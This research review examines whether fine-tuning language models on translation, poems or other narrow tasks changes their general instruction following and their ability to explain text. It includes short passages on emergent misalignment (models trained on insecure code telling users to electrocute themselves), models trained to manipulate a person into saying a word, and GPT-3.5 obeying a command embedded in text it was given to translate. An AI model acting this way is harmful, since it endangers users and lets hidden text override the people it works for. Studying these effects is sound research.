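Tower-v2 followed about half of the IFEval instructions and won 4% of its M-ArenaHard comparisons against Qwen2.5 72B, a strong opponent. Llama-3.3 70B followed 92% of the IFEval instructions but still won only 13% of its comparisons, even though it was also the judge.

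Tower-v2 also had more varied training than the other two translation models. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* describes how the original Tower models learned to translate sentences and whole documents and to correct existing translations. Rei and colleagues report that Tower-v2's data also covered tasks done before and after translation. Tower-v2's higher IFEval score could come from this variety, the model's size, or other factors.

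### Tests that require no writing

Some independent scores for ALMA-R come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tested more than 11,000 models before archiving it. The table compares ALMA-R's results with those of two other 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, one base and one chat. The chat model appears to be an outside developer's version, and its scores come from Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Evaluation Results*. The base model's scores are less certain. They come from Wizwand's *General Language Understanding on Open LLM Leaderboard HuggingFace 2023a (test)*, a collection of results from elsewhere.

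| Test | Base model | ALMA-R | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 59.4 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 82.1 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 55.8 | 49.5 | 55.2 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 37.4 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| What a word refers to (Winogrande) | not listed | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | not listed | 0.0 | 8.8 |

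ALMA-R scores slightly lower than its base model, Llama-2, on the four tests that have scores for both, and the largest drop is on exam questions. It clearly kept most of Llama-2's knowledge. These tests are multiple choice, and the scoring program can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model does not have to write an answer.

GSM8K is the only one of the six tests that requires the model to write its answer, and ALMA-R got nothing right, even with five worked examples in the prompt. That zero alone would not prove much, since similar models also did poorly (the chat model scored 8.8%), but ALMA-R scored zero on IFEval too. It seems to fail when it has to produce something other than a translation, though it can still recognise many correct answers.

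These scores can't show which stage of training caused the failure, but a fairly simple experiment could. ALMA's developers also released two earlier versions of the 13-billion-parameter model, one from after training on ordinary text alone and one from after training on the translation examples. Running both versions and ALMA-R on IFEval with identical prompts would separate the effect of the 58,000 translation examples from the effects of the stages before and after. It would also come close to the missing test of translation-only fine-tuning, except that the starting model had already trained on extra multilingual text.

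### Differences from the poem and maths experiments

Hewitt and colleagues found that base models tuned on poems or maths problems start answering everyday requests. Their results and the near-zero scores differ in too many ways to conclude that they contradict each other.

| | Poems, maths and other narrow tasks | ALMA-R | GemmaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B or OLMo-7B | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-2 9B |
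| Training before the narrow task | None | 12 billion tokens of ordinary text | Up to 56 billion tokens, parallel data first |
| Narrow examples | 374–1,000, with 5–20 passes | 58,000, with two passes | About 196,000, with one pass |
| Training afterwards | None | About 22,000 translation preferences | None described |
| Layout of the examples | A conversation between a user and an assistant | A fixed translation prompt | The same translation prompt |
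| How developers chose when to stop | Quality of answers to general requests | Lowest loss on held-out translations, before the preference stage | After one pass |
| Opponent in the general test | A similar model tuned on 1,030 varied examples | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B |

The difference in opponents alone makes the win rates incomparable. A poem-tuned Llama-2-7B would probably also score close to zero against Qwen2.5 72B. IFEval has no opponent, so its scores are more of a problem, but we can't tell from Hewitt and colleagues' win rates how the poem model would do on it.

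The prompt format may matter more than the amount of data. ALMA-R was trained on 58,000 translation examples and GemmaX on billions of tokens weighted towards parallel data, yet both scored near zero on IFEval. Both started from a base model and were trained with one translation prompt and no general instructions. That prompt has no obvious place for a different request, whereas the poem and maths models were trained in a conversation format that researchers could also use for any other request.

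Training on parallel data doesn't have to produce scores this low. Scholz and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on translations, and its general average fell by at most 8.1 points, probably in part because the model was already instruction-tuned. A model can also translate well without being a poor assistant, as Tower+ 9B does. It also started from Gemma-2 9B, but most of its supervised training was on tasks other than translation.

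### Later translation models

Later tests of released translation models mostly measure whether the models follow instructions about the translation itself. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) gave Tower-7B-v0.2 guidelines for translating social media posts and similar text. The guidelines improved its COMET score by at most 0.6 points and hardly changed its word choice, so the model seems to have largely not followed them.

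Newer models do much better. The 14-billion-parameter model in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) averaged 4.49 out of 5 for following translation instructions, the same as GPT-5.5. In *Index-Translate* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.84 out of 1 on requests to use particular terms, and 0.77 when the request also specified a style and contained structured data. These scores show that a specialised translation model can follow detailed translation instructions, but they don't measure whether it can do other tasks, such as writing a recipe. Qwen-MT-Lumen was also trained specifically to follow instructions, so its score is weak evidence of what a model learns from plain sentence pairs.

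In February 2026, outlets including Android Central (*Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot*) reported that Google Translate's Gemini-based mode sometimes answered text instead of translating it. This behaviour looks like far transfer, but it would be evidence of transfer only if the model had started as a base model and then been trained on nothing but translations. Google has not disclosed the model's earlier training. If it was already instruction-tuned, the reports would show that it kept its existing ability to answer questions.

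## Whether translation-trained models can explain text

A translation model might be able to explain what a passage means, for example what an idiom implies about a person. It might also be able to explain a translation, for example by saying why a particular word is wrong, or to state a rule it learned in fine-tuning, such as always using the informal form of address. A model could have any one of these abilities without the others.

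Searches of preprints found no test of whether a base model can explain text after fine-tuning on translation alone, and no test of how well an instruction-tuned model explains text after such training. The closest evidence comes from models trained on both translations and explanations, and from models trained on narrow tasks other than translation.

### One translation and three explanations

*Boosting LLM Translation Skills without General Ability Loss via Rationale Distillation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes a training example in which a Czech speaker describes a man who brightened every day as a "nebroušený diamant", literally an "uncut diamond". The English translation is "diamond in the rough". Suppose a model translates the phrase correctly and a user then asks what it means.

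| Model's answer | Explanation |
|---|---|
| A person of great value or potential who lacks polish | Right |
| A person who stays cheerful when life is hard | Wrong |
| Diamond in the rough | Missing |

The right answer is close to what Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 wrote about this sentence, and the other two are invented. The wrong answer fits the rest of the sentence, so a grader who didn't know the idiom might accept it. The last answer just repeats the translation.

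The same correct translation is compatible with all three answers because a model can translate an idiom without putting its meaning into other words. It may have seen the idiom paired with its translation in training data. Here it could also get close by translating word for word. In *CLIX* (2025), a study of explaining idioms across languages, about half of the translated expressions that raters found natural were word-for-word translations, and in most of those cases the same idiom existed in the target language.

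Models can also understand an expression but fail to translate it. *Aligning Translation-Specific Understanding to General Understanding in Large Language Models* (2024) describes cases in which GPT-3.5 explained a difficult concept accurately when asked directly, but translated it wrongly or too literally. The paper proposes having the model interpret difficult words in the target language before it translates the sentence. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) also found that the quality of an explanation affects translation. When two 32-billion-parameter models had misunderstood Korean and Turkish idioms, they translated them better with a meaning from the study's idiom dataset in the prompt than with one written by GPT-4o.

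Translation scores, including the idiom scores that Stap and colleagues reported for LLaMA-65B, are therefore weak evidence that a model can explain text. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* describes the two idiom measures. One checks the output for words that would indicate a literal translation. The other compares the translated idiom with reference translations by counting the edits needed to make them match. Neither score would change if the model lost the ability to say what the idiom meant.

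In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) proposed a related experiment. He suggested taking a model that had learned to predict English and French text, training it to answer English questions about the grammar and word meanings of French sentences, and then testing whether it could answer questions about tone. He predicted that, when asked whether an author is angry or sad, the model might define "en colère" as "angry" instead of answering the question.

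Christiano guessed that this version would fail, but thought it more likely to work if training also rewarded plausible-looking answers about tone. He put the chance of a strong positive result at roughly 50%, while a commenter on his post put the chance of a negative result above 80%. Explanations of what is going on in a sentence would be much weaker than translations, according to another comment.

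Translation-only fine-tuning gives a model even less help, because it includes no questions about meaning. However, a base model might respond to training on translations as others did to training on poems and maths problems, and start explaining idioms it knew from pretraining. An instruction-tuned model can usually explain common idioms already, but it might stop doing so after translation training.

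### Training on translations and the model's own comments

Wu and colleagues developed RaDis (rationale distillation), a method that adds explanatory text to parallel data. They had noticed that instruction-tuned models often comment on their translations without being asked. In a sample of 250 sentences, the models did so more than 95% of the time. They call these comments rationales, although some contain no explanation.

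To build the training data, they give an instruction-tuned model a translation request followed by the human reference translation, as if the model had just written it. The model continues the text, usually with a comment. The researchers then attach the comment to the reference translation and fine-tune the same model on the combined response. The loss for each example is:

loss = −log p(translation | request) − log p(rationale | request, translation)

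The request includes the source sentence. The first term is the usual translation loss, and the second trains the model to write the comment after reading the reference translation. The model wrote that comment itself before fine-tuning, so the second term discourages it from moving far from its earlier behaviour. The comment comes after the translation, so it can't serve as a reasoning step for the translation.

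The researchers tested three models with 7 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used human translations between English and Czech, German, Russian or Chinese, in both directions, with five wordings of the request. They trained the models with LoRA for three passes over the data. Plain fine-tuning used the same translations without the comments.

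| Model and training | COMET, into English | COMET, out of English | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Safe responses (%) | School maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, before | 79.0 | 73.4 | 6.51 | 71.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| Llama-2, plain | 81.7 | 82.8 | 1.50 | 2.2 | 37.9 | 4.3 |
| Llama-2, RaDis | 81.2 | 82.6 | 6.56 | 67.9 | 100.0 | 19.5 |
| Mistral, before | 80.8 | 67.8 | 7.67 | 84.9 | 68.5 | 41.6 |
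| Mistral, plain | 82.3 | 84.3 | 1.94 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral, RaDis | 81.9 | 84.4 | 7.57 | 80.3 | 62.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5, before | 80.9 | 82.9 | 8.58 | 88.5 | 99.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5, plain | 83.5 | 85.3 | 3.83 | 4.9 | 27.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5, RaDis | 83.7 | 85.4 | 8.43 | 85.6 | 99.4 | 88.3 |

The AlpacaEval win rates here are against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so they aren't comparable with those of the poem and maths models. The safety column gives the share of 520 unsafe prompts that the model responded to safely.

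The three models translated almost as well with RaDis as with plain fine-tuning, or slightly better. On average across these four general measures and a harder version of AlpacaEval, they kept 91% to 97% of their earlier performance with RaDis and 9% to 24% with plain fine-tuning.

The plain models' AlpacaEval results are the closest thing to a direct test of whether models trained only on translation can explain text. These models win 2–6% of comparisons on everyday requests, so they probably explain idioms badly too, at least without worked examples in the prompt. But this is an inference from general requests.

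RaDis also preserved some of the models' control over formality, although the training data contained no formality requests. When asked for informal German, Qwen2.5 produced it 98.7% of the time before fine-tuning, 53.9% after plain fine-tuning and 87.0% after RaDis. RaDis helped Mistral less, with rates of 73.9%, 25.9% and 46.3% in the same three conditions.

### Whose comments work best

To find out whether the quality of the comments matters, Wu and colleagues also trained Mistral on comments written by two other models.

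| Writer of the comments | COMET, out of English | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Safe responses (%) | School maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral itself | 84.4 | 7.57 | 80.3 | 62.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84.5 | 6.89 | 63.9 | 98.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.7 | 7.00 | 77.4 | 58.3 | 39.4 |

Comments from Llama-3-70B, a much stronger model than Mistral, led to slightly better translations. But Mistral kept more of its general ability when it trained on its own comments, apparently because familiarity with the training text matters more for keeping that ability than how well informed the text is.

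The safety scores are an exception. After fine-tuning with Llama-2's comments, Mistral responded safely to 98.5% of unsafe prompts, up from 68.5% before any fine-tuning. Llama-2's own rate was 100%, so Mistral may have learned some of its caution from Llama-2's comments on ordinary translations.

Training on a model's own words isn't enough. In another comparison, the researchers trained each model on both the reference translation and its own translation of the same sentence. This preserved general ability but hardly improved Llama-2's translations. The two targets are different responses to the same request, so they can pull the parameters in opposite directions. The gradients of the two losses pointed in broadly opposing directions in 24 of 32 layers, whereas with RaDis the translation and comment gradients broadly agreed in 25 of 32.

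Adding comments to a quarter of the training examples prevented much of the damage to instruction following and safety. Protecting mathematical reasoning required comments on a larger share of the examples.

### Errors in the comments

Wu and colleagues evaluated only the comments used for training, so the RaDis results don't show how well the fine-tuned models explain anything. GPT-4o rated the comments for 400 sentence pairs on relevance, clarity and accuracy, with average scores out of 5 of 3.59 for Llama-2, 3.93 for Mistral and 4.82 for Qwen2.5.

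In published examples, some of these comments give the meaning of individual words, facts about the subject or a point of grammar. Others only translate the sentence back or offer an alternative translation, and one is a disclaimer recommending a professional translator for important documents.

Mistral's comment on "diamond in the rough" is accurate, but its explanation of a Czech sentence about a police investigation is not. It correctly identified the verb ending "-la" as feminine singular, but attributed the ending to the lack of a definite article before "policie", which supposedly made the noun neutral. Czech has no articles, and the verb is feminine because "policie" is a feminine noun. Mistral's comment on a German sentence refers to the phrase "have been glad" in the English translation, but the translation doesn't contain that phrase.

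In both cases Mistral was given the correct reference translation. Having an accurate translation doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, even when the model can comment at length. Training on these comments still preserved Mistral's general ability despite the errors, which suggests that RaDis doesn't work by teaching correct facts about language.

### Explaining translation errors

In *xTower*, Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024) trained a model to explain translation errors. They started from TowerBase 13B, a version of Llama-2 with further multilingual pretraining. They write that the existing instruction-tuned Tower models could not explain marked errors well.

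xTower's training data began with 33,442 translations in which people had marked 63,188 errors. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each error and then a corrected translation. In one example, "avalanche beacons" had been translated into German as "Lawinenschilder" ("avalanche signs"). GPT-4 explained that beacons are devices for finding people under the snow and suggested "Lawinensuchgeräte". The researchers trained xTower on these explanations together with ordinary translation data.

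Annotators then rated how well xTower's explanations of translation errors related to the marked words, on a scale from 0 to 6. When people had marked the errors, the average score was 4.4 for English-to-German and 4.3 for Chinese-to-English. The averages fell to 3.5 and 3.4 when the automatic metric XCOMET had marked them, often wrongly. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.40.

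The annotators also judged the usefulness of explanations that had already scored at least 4. They gave 4.6 and 4.4 for help in understanding the error, but only 3.9 and 3.3 for help in writing a better translation. These figures overstate what a user would typically get because they exclude the weaker explanations.

A breakdown of the explanations shows how much xTower depended on being told where the errors were.

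| Marked words | Accurate or useful explanation | Inaccurate or useless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Really an error | 31.3% | 14.1% |
| Not an error | 27.8% | 26.8% |

When the marked words were actually wrong, about 69% of xTower's explanations were accurate. When the marked words were correct, only about half of the explanations were useful, for example because they confirmed that the translation was correct. Others described a nonexistent error or suggested a vague improvement in style.

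xTower's corrections improved the German translations by about 3 COMET points, to 81.3. That doesn't show that the explanations helped, because TowerInstruct, a related model, scored 82.2 by translating the source sentences from scratch. Treviso and colleagues also caution that the explanations may not reflect how the model actually arrives at its corrections.

xTower shows that a translation-oriented model can learn to explain translation errors from tens of thousands of examples. It can't show how much of that ability would appear without them, and the researchers didn't test whether it could explain an idiom in a correct translation.

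### Stating what fine-tuning taught

Language models can sometimes state a fact or rule that their fine-tuning data only implied. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with code names such as "City 50337". No training example identified these places. When asked for the real name of each city, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It also often chose a typical food from the right country.

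All the known cities in the training data were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't just name a close neighbour. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. So the model seems to have worked out the locations during fine-tuning, rather than by recalling a few distances when asked.

In another task, the model learned to predict the outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions with arbitrary names. Given only examples, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6 for a function that divides by 3 and rounds down, it could often write a correct definition of the function. It struggled with more complicated functions.

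The other three tasks involved biased coins, logical variables and functions without names. None of the five tasks involved translation, and the models were already instruction-tuned. Still, training on narrow data with very short answers didn't stop the models from answering other kinds of questions.

The experiment with unnamed functions is the most like translation. The model saw numbers transformed by one of two rules, such as subtracting 1 or multiplying by 3, and nothing in the prompt named either rule. When asked to pick the right pair of rules from a list, it did better than a baseline but still poorly. A translation model that always uses informal Spanish has also learned an unnamed rule, so it might have similar trouble stating that rule.

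Models can also describe their own trained behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as preferring risky gambles, writing insecure code or manoeuvring a person into saying a chosen word. The models could describe the behaviour, though they had not been trained to report it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues tested the same three behaviours on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models.

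With a very small LoRA correction to a single layer, all of the risk-taking model's answers about its attitude to risk matched its training. The rate was 85% for the insecure-code model and 56–66% for the word-game model. Many of the questions called for one word or a number, which requires much less than explaining an idiom.

The researchers could reproduce these answers by adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations. A model could answer "risk" because of a general push towards words about risk, without any detailed knowledge of its own choices. The vectors were specific to each behaviour. Those learned from risky gambles produced matching answers about insecure code only 18–22% of the time.

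Two other studies better support the idea that models can report what they learned. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) found that models could report how much weight they had learned to give different factors in a decision. Training them to explain their decisions made these reports more accurate, including for some decisions outside that training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models to behave harmfully and then reversed the change. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first fine-tuning than they did before it or after the reversal.

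Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much weaker self-knowledge when they asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about capable AI agents in general instead of themselves. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour.

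These findings don't contradict the experiments on cities and risky choices, which tested a single pattern that the researchers had deliberately trained into the model. But they show why a correct self-description needs a comparison, since a translation model that says it usually writes formally could be repeating a common assumption about translation software.

In a translation test, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same instruction-tuned model, one on formal Spanish translations and the other on informal translations of the same sentences. They would then ask each copy which form of address it uses. If both gave the same answer, at least one would be wrong, however plausible the answer sounded. They should keep the fine-tuning short, because a model trained for too long might translate the question into Spanish instead of answering it.

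## Why narrow training can bring out general instruction following

Experiments give some support to four explanations of why a model fine-tuned on poems can write a recipe. The explanations are mostly compatible, but they have different implications for fine-tuning on translation.

### Base models already match answers to requests

Hewitt and colleagues call the relevant ability response ranking. A model has it for a pair of instructions if

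p(right answer | instruction) > p(another instruction's answer | instruction)

They took pairs from the Alpaca training data and counted how often this held. A model that ignored the instruction would pass about half the time.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning on LIMA's varied requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Instruction tuning didn't improve the ranking, so its benefit must come from elsewhere. A model can rank answers correctly and still not give them. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe and the model has only three possible outputs. Suppose also that training then makes answers of every kind 50 times as likely relative to other text.

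| Possible output | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a cake recipe | 90% | 15% |
| A tiramisu recipe | 8% | 68% |
| An explanation of how US states got their names | 2% | 17% |

The recipe is four times as likely as the explanation both before and after training. Training has made the right answer the model's most likely output without teaching it anything new about which answer fits which request.

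Training on responses without requests probably works in roughly this way. An and colleagues got a similar result without any training. They took a prompt that contained four example requests with answers and deleted the requests. GPT-4 rated the replies of two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, about as highly with the shortened prompt as with the full one.

Research on whether models can keep track of people and objects in a story offers a parallel. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compares OLMo 2 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on questions about the story by up to 52.4 percentage points. It had mixed effects on an implicit test of the same ability, where the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Tuning seems to have helped the models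 express what they had tracked without making them better at tracking it.

The response ranking test is fairly easy, however. The wrong answer is a response to another instruction chosen at random, so it is usually about a different subject. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, a model could often pass just by preferring text that mentions tiramisu, which doesn't show that it would prefer a recipe to a restaurant review. Length can also distort the comparison, because each token lowers the probability of the whole response, so a short wrong answer can beat a long right one. This may be partly why even the tuned models fail about a quarter of the time.

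Response ranking explains why making answers in general more likely would be enough for instruction following. It doesn't explain why training on poems would have that effect, since this training directly raises only the probability of poems.

### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the difference between a base model and one that follows instructions is simple, so many kinds of training could produce it by accident. To show how simple it can be, they wrote three rules and combined them with Llama-2-7B, leaving its parameters unchanged. The combined model gives the next token w, after the text x, this probability:

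p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

The rules give each token a score, and each extra point multiplies the token's probability by about 2.7. Z(x) then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 over all tokens.

| Rule | Score | Win rate without this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Favour ending the reply | Starts near 0 and rises by 0.06 with each token | 10.4% |
| Adjust 15 tokens in every context | For example, −5 for "I", −6 for "should" and +1 for a line break | 16.3% |
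| Discourage repetition | −1.5 for tokens already used | 14.3% |

With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of its comparisons with the LIMA-tuned Llama-2-7B. This is about the same as a model trained on maths problems, and ten times the base model's 2.4%. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate considerably, and removing the rule about ending the reply lowered it most. After 100 tokens, that rule makes the token that ends the reply about 400 times as likely, relative to a token with a score of zero.

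The fixed adjustments are partly meant to prevent false refusals, which the base model tends to start with words such as "I" or "We". Suppose the model gives "I" a 30% probability of being the first word and "The" 10%. A score of −5 divides the weight of "I" by about 148, so "The" becomes much more likely than "I" and the model may go on to answer.

None of the rules contains information about cooking or about what makes a good answer. The repetition rule does depend partly on the request, though. The paper describes it as a penalty on words already in the response, but the published code also penalises words in the request. This should make the model less likely to repeat the request or continue with a similar one, both typical failures of a base model.

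The researchers chose the rules and their weights by hand, using general requests, and tested them only on Llama-2-7B. They published three sample answers and thought only one, an explanation of kickball, was really good. More importantly, the experiment shows that a simple change can be enough for instruction following, but it doesn't show that training on poems makes that change. The paper doesn't report whether a poem-tuned model shifts the probabilities of the same tokens, which would test this directly.

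A simple change in a model's output may also involve complicated changes inside it. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, including school maths problems from the dataset that Hewitt and colleagues used. Chopra compared the models' activations, the internal numbers they compute while reading text, before and after training. At a late layer of the maths-tuned model, the activations pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity of 0.968.

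Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. The similarity measured with these features was only 0.708. Fine-tuning also disturbed some features that seemed unrelated to the task. The size of the difference is uncertain because the autoencoder was built for the original model and may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately. The original model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a base model starts answering requests.

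### Instructions in the pretraining data

If a base model's pretraining data included requests and answers, narrow fine-tuning might only be reactivating an earlier round of instruction tuning. The results for OLMo-7B-Feb2024 are important because its developers hadn't deliberately included such data. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024) describes the February model's training data as mostly web text. Ai2's next version, released two months later, added Flan, a large collection of language tasks written as instructions.

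The February model behaved much like Llama-2-7B in the poem and maths experiments. An and colleagues also found that training on responses alone worked with OLMo-7B. Neither effect therefore requires deliberately added instruction data.

But the web contains plenty of requests and answers that no developer added on purpose, such as forum threads, FAQs and exercises with solutions. An and colleagues suggest that models may learn how answers relate to requests from question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange. If so, response ranking comes from this material, and the first and third explanations are two parts of the same one.

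Models trained on historical text allow a stricter check. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They then tuned one version on 1,000 varied examples. The answers came from historical documents, and Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the matching requests. The researchers report that their tuned models are comparable with other historical models whose tuning relied more on modern language models.

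Luo and colleagues didn't try narrow fine-tuning, but someone could fine-tune TypewriterLM on poems alone and then ask it for a recipe. If it wrote one, that would show that the effect doesn't depend on web forums or chatbot conversations. A failure would be harder to interpret because the model is weak. It answers 43.3% of easy science questions in one test correctly, while the base version of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, answers 77.4%.

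Even this test couldn't rule out instructions altogether. Luo and colleagues took some of their example dialogues from catechisms, which teach religious doctrine through questions and answers. *talkie 13b*, talkie-lm's page about a model trained on English from before 1931, lists etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias as sources of the model's instruction-tuning data. People were writing instructions and answers long before the internet, so a large body of text without them may not exist.

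Newer base models are much less suitable for this kind of check because developers often include instruction data in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses more carefully selected text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes adding examples from Flan and the Tülu 3 instruction dataset to prepare the model for later instruction tuning. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing ordinary pretraining text with a large collection of instructions and responses covering dialogue, reasoning, maths and code.

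*FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method for turning ordinary documents into billions of requests and answers. A model can be pretrained on these alone, which makes it hard to call the result a base model in the usual sense.

The Olmo 3 developers also removed the special chat markers from their instruction data and separated the messages with blank lines. This weakens an argument by An and colleagues, who infer from their base models' poor answers before tuning that the models probably hadn't seen many conversations in the chat format used for testing. That may be right, but the models could still have seen many instructions in another format.

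### A translation model without general pretraining

Unlike language models, conventional translation systems learn from parallel data without first learning to predict general text. In *On Instruction-Finetuning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Raunak, Grundkiewicz and Junczys-Dowmunt (2024) started with a 225-million-parameter model trained on about 48 million English–German sentence pairs, which they describe as unable to follow instructions. When they asked it for a specific level of formality, it complied in 75% of formal cases and 25% of informal ones, as would be expected if it ignored the request and translated formally three-quarters of the time.

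They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of ordinary sentence pairs and examples of translation instructions. They collected about 1,000 examples for each of 30 tasks, such as translating into the past tense or in lowercase. They also included 29,000 examples in which an image accompanied the sentence. Special tags separated each instruction from the text to translate.

| Model | Formal accuracy | Informal accuracy |
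|---|---|---|
| Original translation model | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| After fine-tuning on instructions | 94.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 95.5% | 95.0% |

The fine-tuned model could also combine some instructions that it had only seen separately. When told to both write in lowercase and remove profanity, it used lowercase in 93% of cases and removed the profanity in 33%. A small model can evidently learn translation controls from examples, without general pretraining.

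But the fine-tuned model didn't become a general assistant. In one example, the researchers asked for a formal translation of "5 + 5". GPT-3.5-Turbo replied "10", while the fine-tuned model returned "5+5". In another, the source text was a command to add "WTF" to every reply. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed it, while the fine-tuned model translated it. Raunak and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a translation system shouldn't follow instructions in the text it is translating.

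These results fit the view that narrow training brings out an ability learned in pretraining. The original model was trained on tens of millions of translations but didn't follow instructions. However, it is far smaller than the language models in the other experiments, and its training examples had no written requests to translate. A fairer comparison would pretrain only one of two identical networks on general text, then train both on the same parallel data with the same written requests.

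### Why training might favour a broader solution

A set of training examples usually fits more than one behaviour. A model trained on poems could have learned to answer requests in general, or to write a poem when asked for one and otherwise behave as before. Both behaviours would give a low loss on the poems, but the second requires the model to distinguish poem requests from all other text, and nothing in the training data rewards making that distinction.

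Research on emergent misalignment provides some evidence that broad solutions can be easier to learn than narrow ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding by Betley and colleagues that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Turner and colleagues, among others, later produced the same effect with other kinds of harmful data.

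*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found general misalignment much easier to reach than misalignment confined to the training subject, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model is enough to fit the data, and stable if small disturbances don't ruin the fit.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed during training. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice as well while behaving clearly better on other subjects. This is weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to reach, because it comes from a few schedules on one model and one dataset.

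The cause of emergent misalignment is still disputed. Domingues and colleagues list three kinds of explanation. Fine-tuning may strengthen a harmful persona already present in the model, the model may respond to the intent or context that the data imply, or the training process itself may be the cause. Researchers have tested these ideas on different models and data, which makes the results hard to compare.

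Emergent misalignment is also an imperfect comparison for training on poems. Experiments on it usually start with an instruction-tuned model that has had safety training, so some of the harmful behaviour could come from forgetting that training. A base model that starts answering requests after training on poems has no earlier instruction tuning to forget, unless its pretraining data included some.

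Another problem with the idea that training favours broad solutions is that several broad solutions may fit the same data. Writing a chess game in reply to everything is a very broad rule, and the chess-tuned model more or less adopted it. The explanation is useful for prediction only if we can tell in advance which broad rule is easiest for a model to learn.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The activations tended to shift in similar directions, especially when the model represented the two kinds of prompt more similarly before training. New behaviour may therefore spread most easily to requests that the model already processes like its training requests.

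### What the explanations predict for translation

The predictions below are inferences, since none of these experiments tested whether translation-only fine-tuning makes a base model answer everyday requests.

The input determines the output more closely in translation than in poetry writing. A poem's title leaves almost every word of the poem open, while "The library opens at nine" has only a few good Spanish translations. A model can get most of what it needs to predict a translation from the source sentence, whereas predicting a poem relies heavily on its expectations about what kind of text comes next. Training on translations may therefore do less to make answers in general more likely and more to strengthen the model's tendency to translate its input.

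In the tiramisu example, this adds a fourth possible output, the request translated into Spanish. Suppose that, relative to other text, translation training makes ordinary answers 50 times as likely and translations 10,000 times as likely.

| Possible output | Before training | After translation training |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a cake recipe | 89.9% | 6% |
| A tiramisu recipe | 8% | 25% |
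| An explanation of how US states got their names | 2% | 6% |
| The tiramisu request in Spanish | 0.1% | 63% |

These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how a model could stop following instructions while still ranking responses in the same order. The recipe is still four times as likely as the explanation, and more likely than before, but the model translates the request instead.

The balance could also change during training, and a long run could undo an early gain. Researchers could track this by adding the translated request as a third candidate in the response ranking test. They would have to adjust for length, since a one-line translation has an unfair advantage over a full recipe.

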